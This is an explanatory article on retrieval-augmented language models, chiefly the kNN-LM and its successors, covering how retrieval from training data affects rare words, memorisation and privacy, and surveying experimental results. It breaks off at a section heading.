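# Retrieval from training examples as a memory for rare and safety-relevant cases in language models

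## How a language model can look up its training examples

In retrieval from training examples, a language model searches a stored collection of text, called a datastore, each time it answers, and uses the results alongside what it learned in training. The datastore often contains the same text that developers used to train the model. Searching this text again can help because models poorly retain words, facts and kinds of input that appear only a few times in the training data. Some of these rare cases are important for safety, such as an unusual request for dangerous help or a new way around a filter.

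A language model is a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. To write a sentence, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again. The function contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusting them slightly to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, call this stage pre-training. Afterwards, the model has no copy of the text to consult, and whatever it retained of any one sentence is spread across the weights.

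Researchers usually score a model by its perplexity on text it did not train on. They average the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual next word, reverse the sign and exponentiate. A perplexity of 20 means the model did about as well as one choosing evenly among 20 words, so lower is better. Rare words have a large effect on this score. If a model gives probability 0.5 to each of nine words and 0.001 to a tenth, an unusual surname, its perplexity is 2 on the nine and 3.7 on all ten. Raising the surname's probability to 0.1 lowers the perplexity on all ten to about 2.3.

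To predict the next word, a language model first turns the text so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. *Generalization Through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the value of this with the phrases "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote". An English speaker can tell that the same words should follow both phrases, even without being able to name a Dickens book. The paper's hypothesis is that models, too, are better at recognizing similar texts than at predicting what comes next. A datastore makes use of this by pairing the embedding of each stored text with other information, such as the word that followed it or a label that a person gave it. Nearest-neighbour search then compares the embedding of the current input with the stored ones and returns the closest entries. Comparing the input with hundreds of millions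 of entries is slow, so the software groups them into clusters beforehand and searches only the nearest clusters. This is much faster but occasionally misses a neighbour.

### Three ways to use a retrieved example

One option is to leave the model alone and mix the retrieved examples into its output. The nearest-neighbour language model (kNN-LM) of Khandelwal and colleagues works this way. It reads a set of next-word probabilities off the retrieved entries, giving closer entries more weight, and averages them with the model's own:

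final probability = λ × (probability from the neighbours) + (1 − λ) × (probability from the model)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the neighbours count. The surname from before has probability 0.001 from the model and 0.4 from the neighbours, so with λ = 0.25 the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.001, or about 0.1. The formula also limits the damage from useless neighbours. Even if they give the right word no probability, the word keeps three quarters of the probability the model assigned to it.

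Another option, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is to place the retrieved text in the model's input, before the question, so that the model answers using both. RAG relies on large models being able to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which Smith and colleagues describe as learning "without updating model parameters". Class-RAG, a safety classifier with a library of labelled examples, works this way. The model can use more than the next word of the retrieved text, including a date, a label or a line of reasoning. However, the text takes up room in the input, and the model may not use it well.

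The remaining option is to train the model briefly on the retrieved examples. The program adjusts the weights on the current input's neighbours for a few steps, computes the answer and then restores the old weights. The change lasts for only one input, whereas ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers adapt a model to a task by further training, changes the weights for every later user. This option takes the most computation per answer, since each input needs its own small training run.

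### Why weights hold rare cases badly

A phrase that occurs ten thousand times in the training text shifts the model's weights ten thousand times in roughly the same direction, while a phrase that occurs once shifts them only once, and every later example shifts the same weights again. Smith and colleagues collect evidence consistent with this. Models memorise duplicated text more than text that appears once, and they are most likely to retain the examples that came latest in training. Larger models memorise more, but the amounts were small in the models studied by 2023. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data, according to a test that prompts the model with the opening of a passage.

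In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argued that for many natural datasets, a model should retain such examples. The traditional view in machine learning was that it should not, because fitting every oddity and mislabelled item is overfitting.

His argument starts from the fact that a class such as "bird" is a mixture of many kinds of picture, such as one species in foliage or another in flight. The distribution is "long-tailed", meaning that a few kinds are common and many are rare, but the rare ones together make up a substantial share of the data. In a training set of n examples, some kinds will appear exactly once. Such a singleton may come from a kind with a true frequency of around 1/n, in which case more of that kind will turn up in use and fitting the example will help the learner classify them. Or it may be an outlier that will practically never recur, and fitting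 it gains nothing. The learner doesn't know the frequencies and can't tell from one example which case it has, so the only way to avoid losing the useful singletons is to fit all of them.

Feldman turns this into a bound. Let τ₁ be the expected true frequency of a kind, given that it appeared exactly once among the n examples. Writing α for the frequency of a kind and averaging over the possible frequencies,

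τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Any learner's expected error is then at least the best achievable error plus τ₁ times the expected number of singletons that it fails to fit. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common kind has frequency proportional to 1/i. For such a distribution with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are singletons. If there are ten possible labels and the learner guesses on the singletons, it gets nine in ten of them wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. This loss is large compared with the best achievable error in that setting, which is about 15%.

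The result needs several assumptions, and they matter for how far it carries over to text.

- The tail has to include enough kinds with frequencies near 1/n. If every kind is either clearly common or vastly rarer than that, Feldman shows that the cost of ignoring singletons all but vanishes, however many there are. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, makes a similar complaint about a related theorem by other researchers, who argue from information theory that singletons must be memorised: their analysis assumes extreme data in which singletons play a central role.
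- The label of a singleton must be hard to work out from the other examples. Otherwise a model can get it right without memorising anything.
- The observed label must be more likely to be correct than any other. Some noise is tolerable, but the cost of not fitting shrinks with the margin.
- What the learner outputs for one example has to carry over to other examples of the same kind.

Nearest-neighbour rules satisfy the last condition almost by construction. Feldman illustrates this with a rule that copies the label of the closest stored example. If kinds form well-separated clusters, one stored example determines the prediction for its whole kind. The example has to influence the prediction, but the proof doesn't require it to be stored in the weights, so it can be kept in a datastore.

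Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples had high memorisation scores, meaning that models were at least 30 percentage points more likely to label them correctly after training on them. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points lost by removing equally many at random. I think individual pairs of training and test images provide stronger evidence. For 1,298 test images, roughly 2.6% of the test set, accuracy depended significantly on a single training image, and in most cases the two images looked alike. These results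 concern image labels, and the theory fits next-word prediction less closely. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples also help with new combinations of familiar features.

### Kinds of input that no datastore contains

A collection also lacks some kinds of example altogether. The Good–Turing estimate, devised by I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the share of new inputs that will be of these missing kinds. It is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of examples. For instance, if 20,000 of 1,000,000 examples are singletons, meaning the only example of their kind, then an example removed at random has a 2% chance of having no other like it in the collection. A new input from the same source is in nearly the same position as the removed example, so about 2% of new inputs will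 be of kinds that the collection doesn't contain.

The Good–Turing estimate is good when the examples are independent draws from one source. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for large n, whatever the distribution. For a million examples, that means a typical error of at most 0.08 percentage points. The estimate is less accurate on real text, because words and topics cluster within documents. In *Forking* (2026), a Good–Turing estimate of the rate of new continuations was only 86% to 94% of the rate measured on about 49 million tokens of held-out text. The 2% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. That figure also depends on what counts as a kind, because long sentences are almost always unique and broad topics almost never are.

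A datastore built from those million examples contains no examples of the missing kinds, so it can help with them only through similar entries. In Feldman's Zipf example, too, the best achievable error of 15% comes entirely from guessing among ten labels on the 17% of inputs whose kind never appeared.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same estimate to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a model that has only been pre-trained to state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The bound holds for any algorithm that works from the same training examples, including one that stores and recites them perfectly, so a datastore of those examples would not remove the errors. The errors come from birthdays missing from the training data, and the share that appear once is used to estimate how many are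 missing. The bound also assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated. By the formula, its margin of error is nearly 12 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion. A system can avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" or by searching a larger collection.

How much a model can learn about a fact from similar examples depends on the kind of fact. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, distinguish arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, from systematic ones, such as which of two decimals is larger. Similar examples help little with arbitrary facts; other people's birthdays show a model how to write a date but not which date is right. In cases between these extremes, the known examples make some candidates plausible but don't show which are true. The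 team trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more singletons led to more correct proposals that the models could not have seen before. Their theory predicts that if plausible candidates are true half the time, each discovery comes with one falsehood on average. These models worked from their weights alone, but a system that reasons from similar examples would face the same ambiguity.

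### What "rare" means

In experiments on datastores, "rare" can describe a context, a target word or a fact. A rare context is a run of text that seldom or never appeared before, though the next word may be ordinary. For example, "the stonemason's second apprentice picked up the" probably continues with "hammer". A rare target word is an infrequent word that the model has to predict. It can follow a very common context, as a surname follows "my name is", and a datastore may hold many similar contexts without that surname after any of them. A rare fact is one that few documents state. A birthday that appears in one obituary is a rare fact made of common words, and a model can write the sentence fluently, with low perplexity on nearly every word, but get the day wrong.

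Rare classes of input also matter for safety. A safety classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe, may have only a handful of labelled examples of some type of attack, even if each attack uses everyday vocabulary. Of these meanings, this is the closest to Feldman's kinds, since it concerns a group of inputs that share a label. Average accuracy can easily hide failures on such a class. If one request in a thousand belongs to it, a classifier that misses all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. People who want to get past a filter will look for what it misses, so a class that was rare in the training data may not stay rare in use.

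That last problem is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. Kalai and colleagues give a milder example: a model may have trouble saying whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because the question is seldom worded that way in its training text. The Good–Turing estimate assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, so distribution shift makes it unreliable. The 2% could become 10% even if the collection stayed the same. Developers can add entries to a datastore without retraining the model, but the embeddings still come from a model trained on the old data and may place a new kind of input next to the wrong entries.

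### Two places from which private text can leak

Keeping rare examples creates a privacy risk, because a rare example is often about one person. Training text can leak from the weights, when someone recovers it by querying the model without the datastore, or from the datastore, when a query retrieves an entry and its content reaches the output. The weights leak mainly memorised text, and duplicated text is the most exposed, whereas a datastore that keeps its text holds every entry word for word, including those that occur only once.

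Training methods with a formal privacy guarantee limit how much any one example can affect the weights. Feldman argues that these methods reduce accuracy most for rare groups, for the same reason that singletons are worth fitting. With a datastore, developers can instead delete an entry, and the next search will not return it. But if they also trained the model on that entry, the model may still reproduce the text, because deleting the entry does not change the weights.

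## The nearest-neighbour language model

Khandelwal and colleagues built their nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, around an already trained model with 247 million weights. They tested it mainly on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million training tokens. In their central experiment, the datastore held only the articles that the model had already trained on, yet adding it lowered the perplexity on unseen articles by about 14%.

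### From stored contexts to a probability

To build the datastore, a program runs the trained model once over the training text and saves a key and a value for every token. The key is an embedding of the text before the token, and the value is the token itself. The entries for the sentence "Bizet wrote Carmen in Paris" include one with a key for "Bizet wrote" and the value "Carmen", and another with a key for "Bizet wrote Carmen" and the value "in". Real keys cover far more text, at least 1,536 tokens in the WikiText-103 experiments. The 103 million training tokens in that dataset become 103 million entries, and a context that occurs only once gets an entry as precise as any other.

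To predict the next word, the model computes an embedding of the current text in the same way, and the search software returns the k entries with the nearest keys. Khandelwal and colleagues used k = 1,024. They measured distance by subtracting one key from the other, number by number, then squaring the differences and adding them up. A softmax turns these distances into probabilities: it exponentiates the negative of each distance and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1. Neighbours with the same value pool their shares. For a word y,

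p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d) over the neighbours whose value is y) / (sum of exp(−d) over all k neighbours)

where d is a neighbour's distance. The last step is the weighted average from the previous section, with p_LM for the model's own probability:

p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose k is 3 and the neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, have the values A, A and B. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, which add up to 0.553. The word A gets (0.368 + 0.135) / 0.553, or about 0.91, B gets the remaining 0.09, and every other word gets zero. If the model gives A a probability of 0.02 and λ is 0.25, the mixed probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.02, or about 0.24, which is about twelve times the model's probability. If none of the neighbours has the value A, the probability of A falls to 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015.

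The possible gain on a word is therefore much larger than the possible loss. Because perplexity averages logarithms, a twelvefold gain in probability on one word outweighs a loss of a quarter, the largest possible, on each of eight others. In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) found that the neighbours gave the correct token at least as much probability as the model did for only 39% of tokens in the WikiText-103 validation text. Mixing made the other 61% less likely, but perplexity still improved.

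The limit on losses offers less protection when a program uses the mixture to write text, because then it matters which word has the highest probability. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 0.50 and a wrong word 0.20, and the wrong word follows every neighbour. With λ = 0.25, the right word drops to 0.375 and the wrong word rises to 0.40. A program that always picks the most likely word would make a mistake that it would have avoided with the model alone.

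The result also depends heavily on the scale of the distances. At distances of 10, 20 and 30, the nearest neighbour would get almost all the probability. Later versions divide the distances by a number called the temperature before exponentiating them. In the example with distances 1, 2 and 3, a temperature of 10 would lower p_kNN(A) from 0.91 to 0.70, close to the two thirds that weighting the three neighbours equally would give.

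### Perplexity on Wikipedia and on books

Khandelwal and colleagues reported a perplexity of 15.79 on WikiText-103, the best result at the time and 2.9 points better than the original model. However, that figure includes another component, a cache that stores contexts from earlier in the same test article. The cache holds recent text and no training examples. Their separate measurements show how much each part contributes:

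| System | Perplexity on test articles |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 18.65 |
| With the cache of recent text | 18.27 |
| With the datastore of training text | 16.12 |
| With both | 15.79 |

The datastore alone lowered perplexity by 2.53 points, which means it raised the geometric mean probability of the actual next word by 16%. Encyclopaedia articles might be unusually repetitive, so the team repeated the experiment on a collection of books, where perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89. Results improved with more neighbours, up to 1,024, though eight were enough to beat the previous best model.

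They also tested whether a datastore could replace training. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and a model with the same design trained on about 3 billion had a perplexity of 15.17. When the first model could search a datastore of all 3 billion tokens, its perplexity fell to 13.73, lower than the second model's. A random sample of 1.6 billion entries was enough to beat the second model, and perplexity was still falling when the datastore reached 3 billion.

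Both models in this comparison had only 247 million weights, and a larger model could learn more from 3 billion tokens. The comparison also leaves out the storage and computation needed to keep and search those tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues did not report results for adding the datastore to the model trained on all 3 billion tokens, the comparison closest to their WikiText-103 experiment. The datastore can also come from a field that the model has never trained on, but *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (2024) found that perplexity got worse when the datastore and the test text came from different sources.

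### Storage and search time

Each key in the WikiText-103 datastore is a list of 1,024 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is about 2 kilobytes for every token of training text, and He and colleagues give the size of the whole datastore as 200 GB. The model itself would take about half a gigabyte at the same precision.

To make the search feasible, Khandelwal and colleagues used FAISS, an open-source search library, which compressed each key to 64 bytes and sorted the keys into 4,096 clusters. Each search covers the 32 most promising clusters. If the clusters were equal in size, the system would still compare the current text with about 800,000 entries for every token. Building the index took about two hours on one processor, and no further training was necessary. Running the system on the 250,000 tokens of validation text took about 25 minutes.

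He and colleagues measured the speed under controlled conditions, running the model on a graphics processor and the search on 32 ordinary processor cores. The model processed 3,847 tokens a second alone and 277 with the datastore, about 14 times fewer. The 277 figure was measured with distances calculated from the compressed keys, which gave a perplexity of 16.65. The better published perplexity of 16.12 requires the full keys of the retrieved entries, and reading those from disk took more than a second per token.

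Most searches do not help, so skipping some saves time. He and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the context, how much weight the neighbours deserve, and then skipped the half of the searches with the lowest predicted weight. Speed rose to 530 tokens a second with almost no change in perplexity (16.67). By also shortening the keys and removing redundant entries, they made the system up to six times faster, at a perplexity close to that of the full system. Perfect predictions of when the neighbours help would improve accuracy as well as speed. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) calculated that perplexity in their version of the kNN-LM would fall from 19.17 to 14.23 if the system always knew whether to trust the model or the neighbours. No real system can do this, because the calculation uses the correct answer.

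### The claim about rare patterns

Khandelwal and colleagues claim that the datastore helps most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly duplicate a training sentence. Their evidence is a set of examples they found among cases where the neighbours did much better than the model.

One test passage describes a rugby tour that the New Zealand player Joseph Warbrick organised, and ends with the team having a significant impact "on the". The next word, "development", had a probability of 0.124 from the model and 0.998 from the neighbours. Other retrieved passages also ended with an impact "on the" and continued with "district" or "game", but nearly all the weight went to a passage about Warbrick's own impact on the sport. In another example, about the commemoration of Anzac Day, the right word had a probability of only 0.025 from the model. Its probability from the neighbours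 was 0.995 because another article contained almost the same paragraph. After a mention of "Bizet's", the word "Carmen" had a probability of 0.167 from the model and 0.624 from the neighbours, which included passages on Mahler and on a London theatre.

These examples involve different kinds of rarity. "Development" is a common word in a rare context, and so is "honour", the missing word in the Anzac Day passage. "Carmen" is an uncommon word, but it is part of a fact that several articles mention. None of the three shows the datastore recovering an uncommon word from the only passage that contains it. A bigger problem is that the examples were chosen from cases where the neighbours did well. They can show that neighbours sometimes help with rare patterns, but not how often they help or how often they make such predictions worse. A later study by other researchers, *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest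 Neighbor Language Models* (2025), measured this and found no particular improvement for rare contexts.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations of their gain. The first was that the datastore only matched short strings of words. If so, an n-gram model, which predicts the next word by counting which words followed the last few in the training text, should help as much. Mixing one in improved perplexity by only 0.2 points. The second was that the gain came from memorising the training text, in which case a network that had memorised it should help too. The team trained a model without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation, until it predicted every training token perfectly. Its perplexity on the validation text was 28.59, against 17.96 for the ordinary model. Mixing the two improved the ordinary model's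 perplexity by 0.1 points, whereas the datastore improved it by 1.9.

### Why searching old training text helps

A network has enough capacity to memorise all its training text, but Khandelwal and colleagues conjectured that doing so makes its embeddings worse at judging similarity and so less useful for new text. The kNN-LM uses the embeddings of a model that has not memorised everything and stores the text separately. The conjecture fits the experiment with the memorising model, but later work showed that a good part of the kNN-LM's gain does not depend on stored text.

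These models are all transformers. In a transformer's final layer, an attention part gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part then transforms the result. The model bases its own prediction on the feed-forward part's output, but the kNN-LM takes its keys from that part's input, so it finds neighbours using a somewhat different representation of the same context. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the datastore lowered perplexity on the validation text from 17.96 to 16.06 with keys from the feed-forward part's input, but only to 17.07 with keys from its output.

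Xu and colleagues isolated this effect. Their model had 268 million weights and a perplexity of 21.75, which a datastore of nearly 150 million entries lowered to about 19.10. They then replaced the datastore with a trained table with one vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Like the datastore, the table used the input to the model's feed-forward part. The table alone had a perplexity of 22.58, worse than the original model, but mixing its predictions with the model's gave 20.35. This was slightly more than half of the datastore's gain (the team reports 55%), achieved without search or stored examples.

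This makes a drop in perplexity weaker evidence of better memory for rare text. The table and the datastore may help with different words, so this result does not prove that half of the datastore's benefit is unrelated to memory. Stored contexts also clearly contribute something that the table lacks. Perplexity kept falling almost steadily as Xu and colleagues put more of the training text in the datastore, while giving the table several vectors per token brought no consistent improvement. But a random 5% of the entries still helped. Any particular entry has only a one-in-twenty chance of being in such a sample, so the remaining gain probably came mostly from contexts with many similar entries.

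Errors in the search also seemed to help. At a temperature of 1, fast approximate search gave a perplexity of 19.17, compared with 19.74 for exact search with exact distances. Xu and colleagues suggest that exact search relies too much on particular training passages, and that a little noise prevents this. Khandelwal and colleagues had reported that exact distances improved perplexity from 16.5 to 16.06, but they recalculated distances only for neighbours that approximate search had already chosen. After tuning the temperature, Xu and colleagues also found exact distances better on the full datastore. The two sets of results then mostly agree, apart from a small advantage for neighbours chosen by approximate search. That advantage is an average over all tokens. For a rare case with only one relevant entry, a search that misses the entry loses the whole benefit of retrieval, so the settings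 that give the best perplexity may be wrong for rare cases.

Several other explanations for the datastore's benefit failed. Like Khandelwal and colleagues, Xu's team gained nothing by mixing in a model that had overfitted the training text. The datastore still helped when they combined it with another language model, so it was not merely acting as a second model whose errors average out with those of the first.

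Xu and colleagues left open the possibility that the datastore helps by getting around the "softmax bottleneck". The last step of their model turns 1,024 numbers into probabilities for 33,000 tokens. So few numbers cannot produce every possible set of probabilities, and the datastore may have produced some that the model could not. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*. For each position in the test text, they searched for an input to the last step that would reproduce the kNN-LM's probabilities as closely as possible. These inputs gave a perplexity of 16.76, about the same as the kNN-LM's 16.92 and far below the original model's 20.13. The last step can therefore express the better predictions, but the earlier layers do not give it the input it needs to do so.

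Chiang and colleagues proposed a different cause, which they call over-specification. Training sentences often contain details irrelevant to the fact they state, and a model may learn the fact only in combination with those details. The team invented a village of 500 parents, trained models on sentences of the form "[villager], who [description], is the parent of [child]", and tested them on sentences without the description. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, gave the correct children much less probability than a perfect model would, and adding a datastore improved its predictions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model from OpenAI, also failed the test after fine-tuning. The team takes this as a sign that larger models will not solve the problem, but it is thin evidence about today's models.

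Over-specification is likely to be worst for rare facts, because if only one sentence states a fact, the model never sees the fact without that sentence's incidental details. But the datastore was not a very good remedy even in the invented village, where it lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 17.69. A small network that Chiang and colleagues trained on the same keys and values lowered it to 10.76. On WikiText-103 the datastore did better, reaching 16.92 compared with the network's 18.68, though the network used less than 4% of the storage. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still not fully clear why the datastore helps.

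### Small networks that imitate the datastore

Since 2025, several teams have trained networks to reproduce what the search would return, so that the finished system needs no datastore. In *Memory Decoder*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first built an ordinary datastore and searched it for every context in the training text, excluding the context's own entry because it would give away the answer. They then trained a small transformer to match the neighbours' probabilities and to predict the actual next word, weighting the two goals equally. In use, the transformer's output replaces p_kNN in the mixing formula.

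With the smallest GPT-2 model, this network of 124 million weights lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, while a real datastore lowered it to 15.62. With the largest GPT-2, the network lowered it from 14.39 to 10.93 and the datastore to 11.30. The GPT-2 models had no extra training on WikiText-103, so much of the drop comes from giving them new text. Mixing in an ordinary language model of the same size, trained on the same articles, is a better test of the method. This gave a perplexity of 15.95 with the smallest GPT-2 and 12.30 with the largest, so learning from the neighbours lowered perplexity by a further 2.6 and 1.4 points. In a separate speed test on biomedical text, a larger network of about 500 million weights made Qwen2.5-1.5B 1.28 times slower, compared with 2.17 times for a datastore.

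The savings are larger for bigger collections. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, estimate that a datastore of 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, and they replaced it with a network of about 4 gigabytes. On five sets of questions, the network raised the average score of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, from 32.1 to 36.1, while the datastore raised it to 32.6.

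An imitation would not normally beat the original by this much, and the setup of the comparison may be part of the reason. Both teams tuned the mixing weight for their own network but fixed the datastore's weight, λ, at 0.25 in *Memory Decoder* and 0.1 in *MLP Memory*. Khandelwal and colleagues had found that 0.65 worked best when the text was new to the model. Both papers also exaggerate the storage problem. They cite He and colleagues for a WikiText-103 datastore of nearly 500 GB, but the figure in that paper is 200 GB.

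By 2026 the imitating networks had become as large as full language models. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, calculated neighbours for a collection of 207 billion tokens and trained a memory with 6.9 billion weights on the results. Attaching this memory to Pythia-410M raised that model's average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3. That matches Pythia-12B, which has considerably more weights than the pair. But the memory began as a copy of Pythia-6.9B and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Pythia-6.9B scores 36.3 by itself, about one point less than the pair.

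Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, criticise all such training for ignoring the model that the memory is supposed to help. A memory can imitate the neighbours perfectly and still replace the model's correct answer with a wrong one, as in the example with probabilities of 0.375 and 0.40. They recorded Mistral-7B's predictions with relevant passages in its input, then trained a memory to supply only the difference between those predictions and the ones it makes without the passages. If the model is already right, the memory has little to learn. The average score on five sets of questions rose from 32.8 to 34.5, and the system turned 21% fewer correct answers into wrong ones than a system with a memory trained on nearest neighbours. Recording predictions instead of building a datastore also cut the storage needed for training by 95%.

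These networks bring back the original difficulty with rare cases, because they again have to store everything in their weights. Cao and colleagues present only two encouraging examples. In one, the base model gave the surname "Jacobi" a probability of 0.1%, the datastore gave it 9% and their network gave it 69%. The network also cannot have learned to give the right word so much more probability than the neighbours did by imitating them alone.

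The networks can also make training text easier to extract. In the 2026 paper by Wei and colleagues, a memory trained on biology text reproduced 16 tokens of an answer from its training data exactly in 49.7% of cases when given the eight tokens that began the answer. An ordinary model with the same training text and computing budget did so in 42.4%. Developers also can no longer remove a passage by deleting it from the datastore.

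## Testing the nearest-neighbour model on rare words and on reasoning

Khandelwal and colleagues supported their claim about rare patterns with examples in which the neighbours did well. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida and colleagues instead averaged over all the tokens in a test set, and found that the neighbours help mainly with common words. They used GPT2-XL with a datastore of the roughly 117 million training tokens of WikiText-103. This text was new to the model because GPT-2's developers had left Wikipedia out of its training data.

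The standard test articles of WikiText-103 contain few words that are rare in the training articles. The team therefore set aside, as new validation and test sets, the training articles with the highest share of strings, one to four tokens long, that occur only once in the collection. With λ = 0.25, k = 1,024 and a temperature of 10, the datastore lowered perplexity by 25% on the original test articles, from 14.37 to 10.74, but by only 9% on the new ones, from 17.30 to 15.68. Rare words may not explain the whole difference, because articles chosen in this way also share fewer long strings with the datastore.

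### Neighbours and model compared by word frequency

Mixing raises a token's probability only if the neighbours assign it a higher probability than the model does. Nishida and colleagues sorted the tokens of the new test set by their number of entries in the datastore and compared the average probability from each source. For tokens with fewer than about 100,000 entries, the neighbours' average was lower than the model's, and the gap was largest below about 1,000. Above 100,000, the neighbours' average matched or exceeded the model's.

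A token with 100,000 entries makes up about one in 1,170 tokens of the datastore, so no more than about 1,170 of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary can be that common. The neighbours' average was therefore higher than the model's for no more than the most common 2% of the vocabulary, although those tokens make up much of any text. The pattern was similar when the team sorted tokens by their frequency in an open copy of GPT-2's training data, and when they used smaller versions of GPT-2. For the rarest third of the vocabulary, the neighbours' average stayed below the model's at every k they tried, and higher temperatures widened the gap.

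The paper gives figures for four words. The last column follows from the mixing formula with λ = 0.25.

| Word | Entries in the datastore | Cases with the word among the neighbours | Probability from the neighbours | Probability from the model | Mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| intoxicated | 5 | 60% | 0.137 | 0.518 | 0.423 |
| FreeBSD | 6 | 52% | 0.029 | 0.320 | 0.247 |
| recommendation | 966 | 57% | 0.016 | 0.309 | 0.236 |
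| song | 67,141 | 99% | 0.525 | 0.421 | 0.447 |

The model's probabilities for the three rarer words are surprisingly high. The sample passage for "FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, starts with that word, and the model has to predict it when it recurs in the second sentence. A transformer can copy a word from earlier in its input, so a datastore was hardly necessary here. The three nearest entries for this passage had the values "the", "Perl" and "a".

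### Why rare words get so little from the neighbours

The paper's main explanation is that the search usually fails to find the right word. This is true when the search returns few neighbours. With 16 neighbours, the right word was missing in more than half of cases if it had fewer than 10,000 entries. But with 1,024 neighbours, the setting used for the perplexity results, only words with fewer than 10 entries were missing that often. Each of the three rarer words in the table was among the neighbours more than half the time.

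Competition from other words must therefore explain much of the result. "Intoxicated" has five entries, so even if the search finds all of them, the other 1,019 neighbours have different values. With equal weights, the five would get a combined probability of 0.005. The average reached 0.137 because closer entries get more weight, but to match the model's 0.518, each of the five would need about 220 times the average weight of the others. Lowering k removes some of the competition but makes the search more likely to miss the word altogether. This trade-off doesn't arise for a common word, because it can fill hundreds of the 1,024 places.

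In the datastore, the nearest neighbour of a rare word's entry is also usually an entry for a different word. Nishida and colleagues found this in most cases for words with fewer than 10 entries. It is always true of a word with a single entry, since the datastore has no other entry for that word. They also found that the distances between a word's keys and their common centre varied more, relative to their mean, for rare words than for common ones, which they take to mean that rare words are more thinly scattered.

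Compression adds a further error. The software cuts each key of 1,600 numbers into 64 pieces and replaces each piece with the most similar of 256 standard pieces. These fit common words better, so the keys of rare words are distorted more. This distortion probably explains only a little of the result. Across words, its correlation with the benefit from the neighbours was −0.20, which would account for about 4% of the variation.

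### What a missing word costs

At λ = 0.25, a word missing from the neighbours keeps only 75% of its probability from the model. Measured in natural logarithms, the loss is

−ln(0.75) = 0.29 nats

where a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm. The loss is the same whether the model gave the word a probability of 0.5 or 0.0005. If it applied to every token of a text, perplexity would rise by a third. It also grows with λ: at 0.1 it is 0.11 nats, and at 0.65, the value that Khandelwal and colleagues found best when the text was new to the model, it is 1.05 nats. Most of the vocabulary is exposed to this loss at any moment. In *MLP Memory*, Wei and colleagues counted how many tokens receive any probability from 1,024 neighbours, and the average was 251 out of 50,257.

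Retrieval can still pay off if the gains are large enough when the word does turn up. Let h be the share of cases in which the neighbours include the word, and r the ratio of the neighbours' probability to the model's in those cases. Treating r as constant, the average change in log probability is

h × ln(0.75 + 0.25r) − (1 − h) × 0.29

At h = 0.5, this is positive if r is above 2.3. At h = 0.1, r has to be above 50, which is possible only if the model gives the word a low probability. If that probability is 0.001, the neighbours only need to give the word 0.05. A ratio of 50 is impossible for "FreeBSD", because the model already gives it 0.32. Even at that word's actual h of 0.52, the neighbours would need to give it about 0.71 whenever they include it, and they gave it about 0.06.

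### How far this contradicts the original claim

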